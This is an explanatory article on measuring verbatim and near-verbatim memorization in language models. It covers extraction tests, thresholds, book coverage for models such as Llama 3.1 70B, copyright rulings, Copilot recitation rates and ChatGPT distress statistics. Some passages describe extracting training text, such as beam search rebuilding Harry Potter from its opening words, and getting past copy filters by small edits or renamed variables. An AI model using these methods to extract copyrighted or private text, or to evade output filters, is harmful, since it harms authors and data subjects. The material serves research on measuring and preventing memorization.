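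The control articles are the main evidence against this. Only five of the 5,000 passed the loosest test, and the researchers traced all five to text that was online before the training data ended. For example, a 2025 article about the board of a Philippine province used wording found on about 80 similar pages, most of them from 2020. The five matches are probably memorization too. In tests of other models, none of the 2,000 control emails or 10,457 passages from a book published in 2025 passed.

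Allowing more tries also produced few chance matches. For Pythia 2.8B, 4.4% of the training emails had at least a 90% chance of appearing within 500,000 tries, compared with 0.3% of the unseen emails that Hayes and colleagues used as controls.

A control is convincing only if it differs from the training passages in just one way, that the model wasn't trained on it. The OLMo 2 controls were all new articles, while the researchers hadn't selected the training articles by age, and older subjects may be easier to predict. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used a closer match, comparing 5,000 passages from entries dated 2021 to 2023, which were in OLMo 2 32B's training data, with 5,000 from entries dated 2024, which weren't.

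| Suffix length | Training passages, greedy and exact | Expected false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

Ordinary prediction could account for about a quarter of the apparent copying with 10-token suffixes, but only about 5% with 50-token suffixes. The 5% figure is too high, because it rests on a single control passage that turned out to contain older text. The objection therefore matters for short suffixes, but not for suffixes as long as those in the OLMo 2 table.

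Cooper and colleagues also use the controls to choose the probability threshold. They calculate every control passage's extraction probability and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of controls exceed it. They then count the training passages above the threshold and subtract the expected false positives. Keeping false positives low required a threshold of 0.95 for the 10-token test, but only about nine in a million for the 50-token test. With false positives held to about 0.1%, 1.06% of the training passages remained after the subtraction in the 10-token test and 2.64% in the 50-token test. The 50-token test therefore gave evidence of memorization for more passages, even though its raw rate was lower.

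By this standard, the 0.1% threshold in the OLMo 2 table is stricter than necessary to rule out coincidence. But a passage can be memorized without being a practical risk. Some book passages have extraction probabilities around 10^−21, well above those of comparable unseen text, but extracting such a passage with 95% probability would take about 3 × 10^21 tries. Cooper and colleagues therefore call a passage extractably memorized only if its extraction probability exceeds the control threshold and someone could obtain it within a realistic number of tries.

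Controls can also show that a test doesn't measure memorization. An earlier method searches for any prompt that is shorter than the target sentence and makes the model write it. Cooper and colleagues used this method to make Llama 2 13B write a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. It also worked for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training had ended.

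### Larger models and other texts

Exact greedy tests miss more passages in larger models, but the size of the undercount depends on the text. The next table covers three model families. The rates in its last column are all lower bounds, and those for *Gatsby* are calculated from the number of passages the researchers found.

| Model and text | Greedy, exact | Sampling, exact | Sampling, up to five edits |
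|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B, Wikipedia | 0.33% | 1.02% | 1.88% |
| OLMo 2 32B, Wikipedia | 0.61% | 1.61% | 2.57% |
| Pythia 12B, Enron emails | 3.84% | 6.52% | 7.80% |
| Llama 2 7B, *The Great Gatsby* | 0.47% | 1.21% | 1.8% |
| Llama 2 13B, *The Great Gatsby* | 0.79% | 2.46% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, *The Great Gatsby* | 7.24% | 20.91% | 32.3% |

The *Gatsby* rates aren't comparable with the others because the researchers started a new passage every 20 characters. This gave 13,390 overlapping passages, so one well-memorized paragraph counts many times. Rates from the same text can still be compared across models.

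The exact greedy test understates the gap between models in percentage points. On *Gatsby*, Llama 2 70B's rate is 6.5 points higher than the 13B model's by the exact greedy test and about 28 points higher by the loosest test. The gap between the two OLMo 2 models is 0.28 points by the exact greedy test and 0.69 points by the loosest.

Loosening the test for copying can lower or raise the ratio between two models' rates. The larger OLMo 2 model copies 1.8 times as often as the smaller by the exact greedy test, but only 1.4 times as often by the loosest. On *Gatsby*, the ratio between the 70B and 7B models rises from 15 to 18. No single correction factor would convert exact greedy rates into near-verbatim ones, because the loosest rate is about twice the exact greedy rate for Pythia 12B and almost six times for OLMo 2 13B.

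How exactly a model copies depends on the type of text, because some texts are easier to vary slightly. For each passage that a model could reproduce, the researchers calculated how much of the near-verbatim probability came from the exact suffix. On emails, the median share rose from 5% for Pythia 1B to 62% for Pythia 12B, so the larger model copied more exactly. On *Gatsby*, the median share fell as the models grew, from 28% for Llama 2 7B to 13% among passages that only the 70B model could reproduce.

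One possible reason is that the training data contained several editions of the novel with different spelling and punctuation. A larger model might learn them all and split its probability among them. For Llama 2 70B, the near-verbatim test found 1,606 *Gatsby* passages that the exact sampling test had missed, and 1,289 of these had no chance of an exact match.

For the *Gatsby* passages that all three models could reproduce, the median chance of a near-copy rose from 3.7% for the 7B model to 69.3% for the 70B model, so the previous result doesn't mean that the larger model knows the book less well.

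Small differences between studies should be interpreted cautiously, even when the test is the same. Hayes and colleagues reported an exact greedy rate of 3.07% for Pythia 12B on 10,000 Enron emails, and the later study found 3.84% with the same prefix and suffix lengths. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large, so the two teams probably selected the emails differently.

### Defences against exact copying

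A developer can reduce the verbatim rate to zero without removing anything from the model's memory. Ippolito and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with a filter that checks, before the model writes each token, whether that token would complete a ten-token run that occurs in the training data. If so, the filter sets the token's probability to zero, and the model has to continue with another. To save space, they stored only runs that occurred at least ten times in the Pile. These runs took up 1.6 gigabytes.

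The filter makes an exact 50-token match impossible for the text it covers, so a verbatim test will always report zero for that text. But suppose the model changes tokens 1, 11, 21, 31 and 41 of the suffix and copies the rest. No run of ten tokens matches the original, counting the prefix too, so the answer would pass the filter. It would still count as a copy in the OLMo 2 test, because it is only five edits away from the original.

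With the filter on, the GPT-Neo models similarly changed punctuation, introduced spelling errors or swapped "and" for "&", and then returned to the memorized text. The filter greatly reduced the similarity to heavily repeated passages, but the average BLEU score stayed around 0.6 for all model sizes. That is below the 0.75 cut-off, although an average doesn't show how many individual answers exceeded it.

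Ippolito and colleagues also tested a commercial filter. GitHub's code assistant Copilot had an option to block suggestions that overlapped with public code, apparently by about 150 characters or more. When they typed the opening of a well-known function from the video game *Quake*, Copilot stopped before completing it. When they translated the variable names into French, Copilot completed the function with French names.

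Goldfish Loss changes the training instead of the output. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024) introduced the method and tested it with both exact matching and ROUGE-L. The method leaves some tokens out of the training loss, so the model isn't trained to predict them and has to guess when it reaches them. Whether a token is left out depends on the tokens just before it, so identical copies of a passage lose the same ones.

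Goldfish Loss also lowers the verbatim rate by design. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, it left 2% of tokens out of the training loss, or about one in every 50-token suffix. If wrong predictions at those tokens were its only effect, a five-edit test would detect almost as much copying as before, and ROUGE-L over 500 tokens would stay around 0.98. The actual ROUGE-L scores were below 0.4. The models evidently did not return to the original text after a wrong prediction, so Goldfish Loss reduced near-exact copying as well.

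Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested Goldfish Loss at larger scale in *Apertus* and concluded that it effectively prevents verbatim memorization. The models' ROUGE-L scores were nearly equal for seen and unseen books, which suggests that near-copies were rare too. But an average over 500-token suffixes could hide a few short near-copies. A five-edit test on 50-token suffixes would detect these more directly.

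Goldfish Loss probably works less well on texts that exist in several versions. If two copies differ in punctuation, the method may leave out different tokens from each, and the model could learn from one copy what it missed in the other. Goldfish Loss also doesn't eliminate memorization when developers train an existing model further on a smaller set of texts. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) found an average memorization rate of 6.05% with Goldfish Loss in that setting, compared with 5.45% for n-gram regularization and 8.29% for stopping the training early.

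### What developers' figures measure

Developers' reports use different definitions of memorization. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, the usual measure is exact matching under greedy decoding, and the 2024 reports on Google's Gemini 1.5 and Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3 all relied on greedy decoding. Other reported measures include 32-token exact matches for Pythia and average ROUGE-L scores for Apertus.

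An exact greedy rate corresponds to the first row of the OLMo 2 table. For OLMo 2 32B, the exact greedy test found less than a quarter of the passages that the model could reproduce almost word for word (61 of at least 257). The share could be quite different for another developer's model, as the results for Pythia and Llama 2 show, so readers can't estimate a near-verbatim rate from the exact one.

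Hayes and colleagues point out that the greedy figures in these reports may also overstate copying in ordinary use, since most people don't ask for the same passage dozens of times. The same figures may still understate what a determined user could extract.

Developers could publish more informative figures with little extra computation. Anyone who has run the exact greedy test already has the model's answers and can count the edits in them without running the model again. For OLMo 2 32B, that step alone raises the rate from 0.61% to 1.62%. Calculating the exact sampling rate takes one more pass per passage. Only combining sampling with edits requires much more computation, about 20 times as much as the greedy test.

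## One book or the average: Llama 3.1 and Harry Potter

The OLMo 2 tests gave one rate for 10,000 unrelated articles. An author who sues a developer wants to know the rate for one book, and an average over a large collection is a poor estimate of it.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured memorization both in individual books and on average across many books. They tested open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used to train its Llama models. To estimate the average, they drew 4,000 books at random and took ten 100-token passages from each. They counted a passage as memorized if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of continuing the first 50 tokens with exactly the last 50. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in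 2024, had memorized about 0.6% of the passages, the highest rate of the 13 models in this test. Yet the same model could reproduce about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in 50-token pieces.

A random sample like this can't reveal a memorized book. Any given book has about a 2% chance of being among the 4,000. Even if it is included and the model has memorized all of it, its ten successes among the 40,000 passages raise the average by only 0.025 percentage points. Companies sued for copyright infringement have nevertheless relied on low averages to call memorization a rare bug.

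### The sliding window

To measure a single book, the researchers moved a window through its text:

1. Take the first 100 tokens of the book and split them into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix.
2. Calculate the suffix's extraction probability, assuming that the model samples from its 40 most probable tokens at each step.
3. Move 10 characters forward and repeat, until the end of the book.
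4. Give each character the highest extraction probability of any suffix that covers it.

Coverage at a given threshold is the share of the book's characters whose value reaches that threshold. Counting characters makes it possible to compare models that divide text into tokens differently. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters and about 27,000 windows, because a new window starts about every ten characters. The windows overlap heavily because outsiders don't know where the developer cut the text during training, and a passage may be easy to extract from one starting point and hard from another. Moving one character at a time would have found slightly more extractable text but taken ten times as much computation.

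Coverage is a generous measure because a character counts if just one of the suffixes covering it reaches the threshold. Fifty tokens are usually 150 to 200 characters, so 15 to 20 suffixes cover each character. The table below shows the size of this effect by comparing coverage of *Gatsby* with the share of passages that the same models could reproduce in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. Both columns use exact matches, 50-token prefixes and suffixes, and a 0.1% threshold.

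| Model | Share of passages | Share of characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.21% | 5.15% |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.46% | 12.51% |
| Llama 2 70B | 20.91% | 71.82% |

Counting characters instead of passages multiplies the rate by three to five. The share of passages is better for estimating how often a randomly chosen starting point works, and coverage for estimating how much of the book someone could assemble from pieces.

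The 96% for *Harry Potter* and the 0.6% for Books3 therefore differ partly because they have different denominators, but this can't explain most of the gap. One suffix covers at most about 200 characters and the windows are 10 characters apart, so at least about 5% of the windows must reach the threshold to cover 96% of the book. That is about eight times the average for Books3, and the true share is probably much higher.

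### *Harry Potter* at four thresholds

The next table shows coverage of two books by three models trained on Books3. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff in a suit against Meta.

| Book and model | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B | 96.27% | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| *Harry Potter*, Llama 1 65B | 34.83% | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
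| *Harry Potter*, Pythia 12B | 0.41% | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| *Sandman Slim*, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.43% | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| *Sandman Slim*, Llama 1 65B | 0.32% | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| *Sandman Slim*, Pythia 12B | 0.36% | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

A passage at the 50% threshold takes two tries on average to extract, and one at the 0.1% threshold takes a thousand. Someone who already had the prefixes could therefore get over two-fifths of *Harry Potter* out of Llama 3.1 70B with a couple of tries per passage.

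For *Harry Potter*, the three models rank in the same order at every threshold, but the ratio between the two Llama models' coverage depends heavily on the threshold. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage is 2.8 times Llama 1 65B's at the 0.1% threshold and almost ten times at 50%. More than half of Llama 1 65B's coverage comes from passages it has less than a 10% chance of reproducing, which are no longer counted as the threshold rises.

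The order does change for *Sandman Slim*. Llama 3.1 70B has the higher coverage at 0.1% and 1%, but the much smaller Pythia 12B overtakes it at 10% and has more than twice its coverage at 50%. This reversal matters little because the amounts are tiny. In a novel of 500,000 characters, 0.32% is 1,600 characters, about the length of a copyright page. Cooper and colleagues found that copyright notices were nearly all that the models could reproduce from most books, so Pythia 12B may be better at reproducing publishers' standard wording.

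### One book can't rank the models

The choice of book can reverse a much larger difference. At the 0.1% threshold, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B covers 58.21% of *Harry Potter* and Llama 2 70B covers 36.41%. For George Orwell's *1984*, the figures are 30.59% for Qwen and 71.21% for Llama 2. Plaintiffs suing over these two books would reach opposite conclusions about which model copies more.

The researchers ran the sliding window on 200 books and 14 models. The first version of the study, from 2025, had 36 books. For Llama 3.1 70B, coverage of most books was below 2%, but at least 15 books (over 7%) had more than half their text covered, including *The Hobbit*, *Ulysses* and John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. The researchers picked half of the 200 books themselves and included many bestsellers because they suspected that models would know them well, so this percentage doesn't apply to books in general.

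Even an average over one author's books can hide large differences between them. Llama 3.1 70B covers 14.26% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 0.91% of *The Water Dancer* and none of *The Beautiful Struggle*.

All these figures come from 50-token prefixes, and for some books a longer prefix gives much higher coverage. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rises from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. Longer prefixes made much less difference for Junot Díaz's *This Is How You Lose Her*, which the model seems to have barely memorized. The standard test can therefore give two books similarly low coverage even when the model has memorized far more of one than of the other.

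### The case for 0.1%

Cooper and colleagues chose 0.1% as a threshold for scientific evidence of memorization and ran more than 300 control tests to rule out chance matches.

One set of tests checked whether Phi 4, a Microsoft model, could reproduce passages from copyrighted books. Its developers had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. Phi 4 could reproduce passages from only four places in *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were widely copied quotations that were probably in its training data from other sources, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama.

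In the other set, they gave Llama models books published in 2025, after the models were trained. In Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, no passage came close to the threshold except the copyright notice and popular quotations. Even with prefixes of 200 to 800 tokens, the most probable of about 62,000 suffixes had a probability of roughly one in 10 quadrillion, 13 orders of magnitude below 0.1%. The researchers conclude that they could have set the threshold much lower, and that their coverage figures almost certainly understate memorization.

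Evidence that a model contains a passage doesn't show that people will extract it. The researchers suggest that copyright law may need a higher threshold, because a passage that takes thousands of prompts to appear once may pose little practical risk. The test is also an unrealistic way to reconstruct a book, since someone would already need half of the book to use as prefixes and couldn't tell which of a thousand answers was the real text. A person who makes that much effort may also deserve some of the blame for the copy.

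One reason to doubt that 0.1% is too low for practical purposes is scale. If a million people each gave the model the same prefix once, about a thousand of them would get the exact suffix.

The second comes from the researchers' later work on near-verbatim copying. They report that beam search can often produce a passage almost word for word in a single try, even when the passage's exact extraction probability is near 0.1%. Beam search gives the same result every time, and a near-copy may be far more probable than the exact text.

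"One try" means one run of the search, which requires control over how the model picks its tokens. People who download Llama have that control, but users of commercial chatbots generally don't. The number of random tries is therefore a poor measure of risk for open-weight models and a more reasonable one for chatbots.

The researchers also showed that someone could extract *Harry Potter* without already having half of it. They gave Llama 3.1 70B only the words "Mr. and Mrs. D" from the novel's first line and used beam search to generate 50 tokens at a time. Each new prompt consisted of up to 3,000 tokens of the text so far, nearly all of it generated by the model. Llama tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so the program inserted the next chapter heading and continued. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The researchers describe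 this as an extreme case, unlike most of the books they tested.

### Memorized text that nobody could extract

To see how far below 0.1% the threshold could go, Cooper and colleagues set a separate threshold for each book in their 2026 follow-up. They compared each book with a newer one by the same author, published after Llama 3.1's training. For *The Hunger Games*, they used Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*. They first removed the newer book's quotations of older texts, such as lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", because the model could have memorized those. They then set the threshold at the highest extraction probability of any remaining passage.

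The resulting thresholds ranged from 10^−27 to 10^−21. These correspond to a typical probability of 29% to 38% per token for a 50-token suffix, compared with 87% for the 0.1% threshold. The next table compares Llama 3.1 70B's coverage at the two thresholds.

| Book | 0.1% threshold | Threshold from the newer book |
|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 10.14% | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 14.21% | 53.3% |
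| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 14.26% | 31.3% |

*The Da Vinci Code* moves from last place to first. The model has apparently memorized most of it, but too weakly for most passages to reach 0.1%. The model has memorized much less of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but a larger share of the memorized text is easy to extract.

These thresholds are less secure than 0.1%, because each depends on a single passage in a single comparison book, and a different book by the same author might have given a higher one. But the result doesn't depend on their exact values. Raising each threshold 100,000-fold reduced coverage to 55.6%, 46.4% and 28.4% but left the books in the same order. The method also doesn't find memorization everywhere, since only one passage in a fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, exceeded the threshold.

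The model contains about 68% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but most of that text is out of reach even for a very persistent user sampling answers. With 100,000 tries per passage and a required 95% chance of success, the user could get 12.3% of the book in exact copies, or at least 18.7% if up to five token edits are allowed.

### Counting copied blocks in a long answer

The sliding window gives the model fresh text from the book at every step. A different count is necessary when a model writes thousands of words from a short opening, because one missing line would put everything after it out of place. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, count such copying in blocks of words:

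1. Find the longest run of words that the book and the output share, then repeat the search in the text before and after it.
2. Join neighbouring runs if at most two words separate them in each text, and discard any block with fewer than 20 matching words.
3. Join the remaining blocks across gaps of up to ten words, and discard any block with fewer than 100 matching words.
4. Add up the matching words in the blocks that remain and divide by the number of words in the book.

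Both joining steps also require the gaps in the two texts to be nearly the same length, so that the method doesn't join unrelated passages. In one example from *Frankenstein*, the method joined six short runs into one block of 141 words. In an example from *The Da Vinci Code*, the runs were too short and too far apart, so none counted.

The 100-word minimum is about 130 tokens, more than twice the standard suffix. The researchers set it high because they didn't know what the commercial models had trained on, so the copied text itself had to be convincing evidence. They accept that the method will miss some real copying. It doesn't count passages that appear in the wrong order, for instance, or changed words inside a block.

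The limits on gaps can greatly change the measured rate. Suppose a model copies 15 words, changes the next two, and repeats this pattern for a whole chapter. Step 2 joins all the runs, and about 88% of the chapter counts as copied. If the model changes three words each time, step 2 joins nothing and discards every 15-word run, so the measured rate is zero even though 83% of the words still match.

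Coverage and this block count are both shares of a book, but they shouldn't be compared directly. Coverage can include an isolated 50-token passage that the model reproduces once in a thousand tries, while the block count includes only long stretches that the model wrote in one particular run.

### What the courts had to decide

Copyright cases usually concern particular works, so a rate for a whole training set is of limited use to a judge. Ahmed and colleagues describe two US rulings on training with books, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* (June 2025). Both held that such training can be fair use, an exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The judges also noted that the authors who sued had no compelling evidence that the models could output legally relevant copies of their books.

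The measurements for Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* fit that conclusion. Even at the lenient 0.1% threshold, none of the 14 models covered more than 0.43% of the novel. Most of the other plaintiffs' books in the Meta case gave similar results, but a suitable test finds a substantial amount of memorized text from Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The lack of evidence in court therefore doesn't establish that Llama had memorized none of the plaintiffs' work.

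These differences also affect who can sue together, because plaintiffs in a US class action have to show that their claims raise common questions. Cooper and colleagues argue that claims about memorization are poorly suited to class actions, since each combination of book and model needs its own test. Mark Lemley, a law professor and coauthor of the paper, has represented AI companies in copyright cases, but the figures for Coates's three books support the argument.

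By contrast, a Munich court ruled in November 2025 that song lyrics memorized inside a model and lyrics in its output can both be infringing copies. The German music rights society GEMA had brought the case against OpenAI. Simple prompts produced the lyrics, which makes it easier to argue that the developer is responsible than when a user needs a thousand tries or a special search. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026.

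A threshold designed for books can fail on shorter works such as song lyrics. Suppose a model copies a 40-word chorus from a 200-word song. The chorus is about 53 tokens, so it could meet the standard 50-token threshold, but the block count would exclude it because it has fewer than 100 words. A fixed minimum length treats this the same as copying 40 words from an 80,000-word novel. Only the share of the work copied distinguishes the two, at 20% of the song and 0.05% of the novel.

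The appropriate probability threshold also depends on whether the law is concerned with the copy inside the model or only the copy in its output. If memorized text inside a model can itself infringe, as the Munich court held, even passages that nobody could realistically extract may matter, and the 68.5% for *The Da Vinci Code* is the more relevant figure. If only the output counts, the relevant figure is how much text users can obtain in a realistic number of tries. That figure is more useful in the US, where courts had so far been unreceptive to the argument that a model is itself a derivative work of its training books.

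## Rates in ordinary use: characters, answers and users

Most chatbot users ask for things like a tutorial, a letter or a film review rather than trying to extract a passage, and they may publish the answer without knowing that parts of it already exist online. Measured rates of copying in ordinary use range from nearly 100% to less than 0.01%, depending on the minimum length of a match and the unit used in the denominator.

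### Copied characters

For *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024), Aerni, Rando and colleagues gave 3,696 everyday prompts to 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. The prompts covered 15 tasks, including satire, recommendation letters and encyclopedia articles. The developers hadn't disclosed their training data, so the researchers looked for matches to the models' answers in 10 terabytes of web text from March 2022 or earlier.

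Their main measure is the overlap rate, the share of an answer's characters that lie in strings of at least 50 characters found word for word in the web text. They exclude any part of a match that also appears in the prompt, so repeating a quotation the user supplied doesn't count. In an answer of 2,000 characters, a single 50-character match gives an overlap rate of 2.5%, while a single 49-character match gives zero.

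The average overlap rate ranged from about 7% for Google's Gemini models to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. Texts that explain or inform had three to ten times as much overlap as creative writing, and encyclopedia articles averaged over 27%. The researchers found similar rates in 72,839 real conversations with older models. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are no guide to current ones.

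A 50-character match is weak evidence of memorization. It is eight or nine words long, no more than a third of a typical 50-token suffix. Some matched strings were distinctive, such as part of a sentence about the natural frequency of microwaves, which appeared on only a handful of web pages. Others were stock phrases like "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse".

To estimate how much of the overlap comes from memorization, Aerni and colleagues asked the models for news articles about events from before and after their training data ended. The overlap rate was almost twice as high for the earlier events. Roughly half of the overlap in those articles would therefore probably have occurred without memorization, because news reports share many phrases. But the search must also have missed some real copying, because the web text lacks private sources and anything newer than March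 2022.

### From characters to answers

The same answers give very different rates when the unit is the answer and the threshold is the length of its longest match.

| Longest match | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| At least 30 characters | Almost all |
| At least 100 characters | About 2.5% |
| At least 1,000 characters | About 0.01% |

The last figure, 0.01%, represents only about five of the roughly 50,000 answers the researchers collected. One was a tutorial on setting up a web server, in which Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 1,024 characters of code. In another, Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes.

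Most of the overlap comes from answers without any long match. Even if every answer with a 100-character match were copied in full, those answers would add only about 2.5 percentage points to the average overlap, which ranges from 7% to 15% across models. The overlap rate therefore mainly measures short, often ordinary phrases. The 2.5% and 0.01% figures are more useful to someone worried about copyright.

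The choice between the two kinds of rate can also change whether a safeguard appears to work. When Aerni and colleagues instructed the models to write only text that nobody could find online, the average overlap rate of the Llama 3.1 models fell from around 16% to around 6%. But models given this instruction still occasionally reproduced strings of 600 to 700 characters. A milder instruction, adapted from the one Anthropic used for its public chatbot, reduced only matches shorter than about 100 characters.

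### Film reviews by models and by people

People repeat existing phrases too, so the researchers ran the same search on human writing. For film reviews, they compared 4,388 that people had posted on IMDb since May 2024 with three that each model wrote about each film. The human reviews were too recent to be in the web text or in any model's training data.

The models copied more at moderate lengths, where a larger share of their reviews contained a match, but people copied more at the longest lengths. The comparison also depended on which average was used. The median overlap rate was zero for people and above zero for every model. But the human mean was over 7%, so people were not clearly more original than the models on reviews, though they had been on short stories and simple explanations.

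This is because a few reviewers plagiarized. The researchers traced all 135 human reviews with an overlap rate of at least 80% and found that 101 had copied older IMDb reviews and 21 had copied other websites.

But these 135 reviews are only 3.1% of the sample, so if every review counts equally, they contribute at most 3.1 of the mean's 7 percentage points. The rest must come from reviews with less overlap, which the researchers did not trace. Some of these reviews may be partly plagiarized, and others may quote the film or use common phrases.

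The mean and the median can rank two groups differently. Suppose 7 out of 100 people copy an entire review and the other 93 write their own, while a model writes 100 reviews that each contain 5% matched text. The people have a higher mean share of matched text than the model (7% against 5%) but a lower median (zero against 5%).

The median describes the typical text, so it would stay at zero even if 49 of the 100 people plagiarized. The mean would rise, but it could be the same whether a few texts were copied wholesale or every text overlapped a little. As in extraction tests, the full distribution of match lengths is more informative than either average.

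The comparison group matters too. IMDb reviewers can paste in someone else's work, rather than just repeat a phrase without noticing. Aerni and colleagues expect that people without internet access would show even less overlap, so the gap between models and honest human writers is probably larger than the paper's reported averages.

### Copilot: suggestions and weeks of use

A developer that can observe its users can count copying per person as well as per answer. GitHub (2021) did this for an early version of its code assistant, Copilot. Albert Ziegler, a GitHub engineer, analysed 453,780 Python suggestions from an internal trial with nearly 300 employees. The suggestions came from 396 user-weeks, each a calendar week in which one person used Copilot on Python.

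Ziegler narrowed the suggestions down in three steps:

1. Software kept suggestions that shared a sequence of at least 60 "words" with the training code. Brackets and punctuation marks counted as words, so 60 of them fill about six average lines.
2. He removed near-repeats, which often arose when Copilot offered almost the same suggestion again after the programmer had typed a comment.
3. He removed repetitive patterns, standard lists such as the prime numbers, and code that almost anyone would write the same way. He called what remained recitations.

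| Counted as copying | Number | Share of suggestions | Number per user-week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of at least 60 words | 473 | 0.104% | 1.19 |
| Without near-repeats | 185 | 0.041% | 0.47 |
| Recitations | 41 | 0.009% | 0.10 |

GitHub reports the last row as one recitation every 10 user-weeks, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 13 weeks. Users received 453,780 suggestions over 396 user-weeks, or about 1,146 per user-week. Multiplying 1,146 by the 0.009% rate per suggestion gives 0.10 recitations per user-week.

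For these employees, "one in 11,000 suggestions" and "one every ten weeks" are the same rate, though the first sounds much rarer. The conversion depends on how many suggestions a person sees each week. At the same rate per suggestion, a programmer who sees 200 a week would get one recitation in about 55 weeks.

The at-least-once formula gives each user about a 10% chance of seeing a recitation in a given week and 65% over ten weeks, if recitations are spread evenly. But they were concentrated at the start of files, where Copilot had little of the user's own code to build on. Someone who starts many small projects would therefore see more of them than someone who maintains one large program. GitHub later made Copilot wait until a file had some content, so the newer version would not have shown some of the 41 recitations.

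The content of the recitations also affects how much the rate matters. All 41 recitations matched code that appears in at least 10 files, and 35 matched code that appears in more than 100. One was the GNU General Public License, a standard legal text that appeared about 700,000 times in Copilot's training data.

GitHub estimates that about 17% of the overlaps would be recitations if the software showed users every overlap it found. That is about 80 of the 473, so removing near-repeats roughly halved the number of recitations. Counting each recitation once makes sense for measuring how many different pieces of code Copilot copied, but the share of suggestions shown to users that are recitations should include repeats in the numerator, since the denominator already includes them.

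Commentators have also quoted the rate without saying what counted as copying. TechnoLlama's *Is GitHub's Copilot potentially infringing copyright* gives the figure as 0.1% of the time, citing Ziegler's study. That fits the 473 suggestions that passed the automatic filter. Ziegler then rejected most of these as repeats or as too ordinary to call copying, and counted fewer than a tenth of them as recitations.

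### Distress per user and per message

Copilot's rate per user-week counts every recitation, so someone who gets two in a week adds two to the total. A rate per user counts each affected person once, however often the event occurs. In October 2025, OpenAI published rates per weekly user and per message for three kinds of distress in ChatGPT conversations.

| Signs of | Share of users in a week | Share of messages | Ratio |
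|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 7 |
| Suicidal planning or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% | 3 |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 5 |

The share of users is higher because one message is enough to count a person, and all that person's other messages enlarge only the message denominator. The ratio has a simple form:

share of users / share of messages = messages per user / flagged messages per flagged user

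Both quantities on the right are averages. A flagged message is one that shows signs of distress. If the average user sends 28 messages a week, 10,000 users send 280,000. At OpenAI's rates, 28 of those messages and 7 of those users would show signs of psychosis or mania, an average of 4 flagged messages per flagged user.

If each user sent 28 messages a week (an invented figure) and flagged messages were spread at random, about 0.28% of users would have at least one, four times the reported share. Someone who shows signs of psychosis in one message is likely to show them in others, so the flagged messages come from fewer people.

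The share of users who show signs of distress can be lower than the share of messages that do, because a few distressed people may use the model heavily. If 99 people send one ordinary message each and one person in crisis sends 901 messages, all flagged for distress, then the rate is 1% of users but about 90% of messages.

For suicide, OpenAI also used different criteria for the two shares. It counted users whose conversations had explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, but messages with explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. Because the message criterion is broader, applying either criterion to both units would make the user share at least 3 times the message share, and probably more.

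The share of users is the right figure for estimating how many people may need help. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. The number would be higher over a month, because more people would have at least one such conversation. The share of messages is better for estimating how often ChatGPT has to respond well, or how much work a team reviewing flagged messages would have.

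Both shares are uncertain because the signs are rare. Suppose a classifier catches every message with signs of psychosis or mania but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. If 100 in a million messages had these signs, it would flag those 100 and about 1,000 others, so the uncorrected rate would be 0.11% instead of 0.01%. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease and warns that its estimates may change substantially.

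OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users but gives no new rates of distress. If the old rate of 0.15% still applied, it would correspond to 1.35 million people.

### How often the answers fall short

These rates measure distress among users rather than failures by the model. For live conversations in October 2025, OpenAI published only how much the share of undesired answers had fallen since August.

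| Area | Undesired answers on a difficult test, before and after the update | Fall in live conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 73% and 8% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% and 9% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% and 3% | About 80% |

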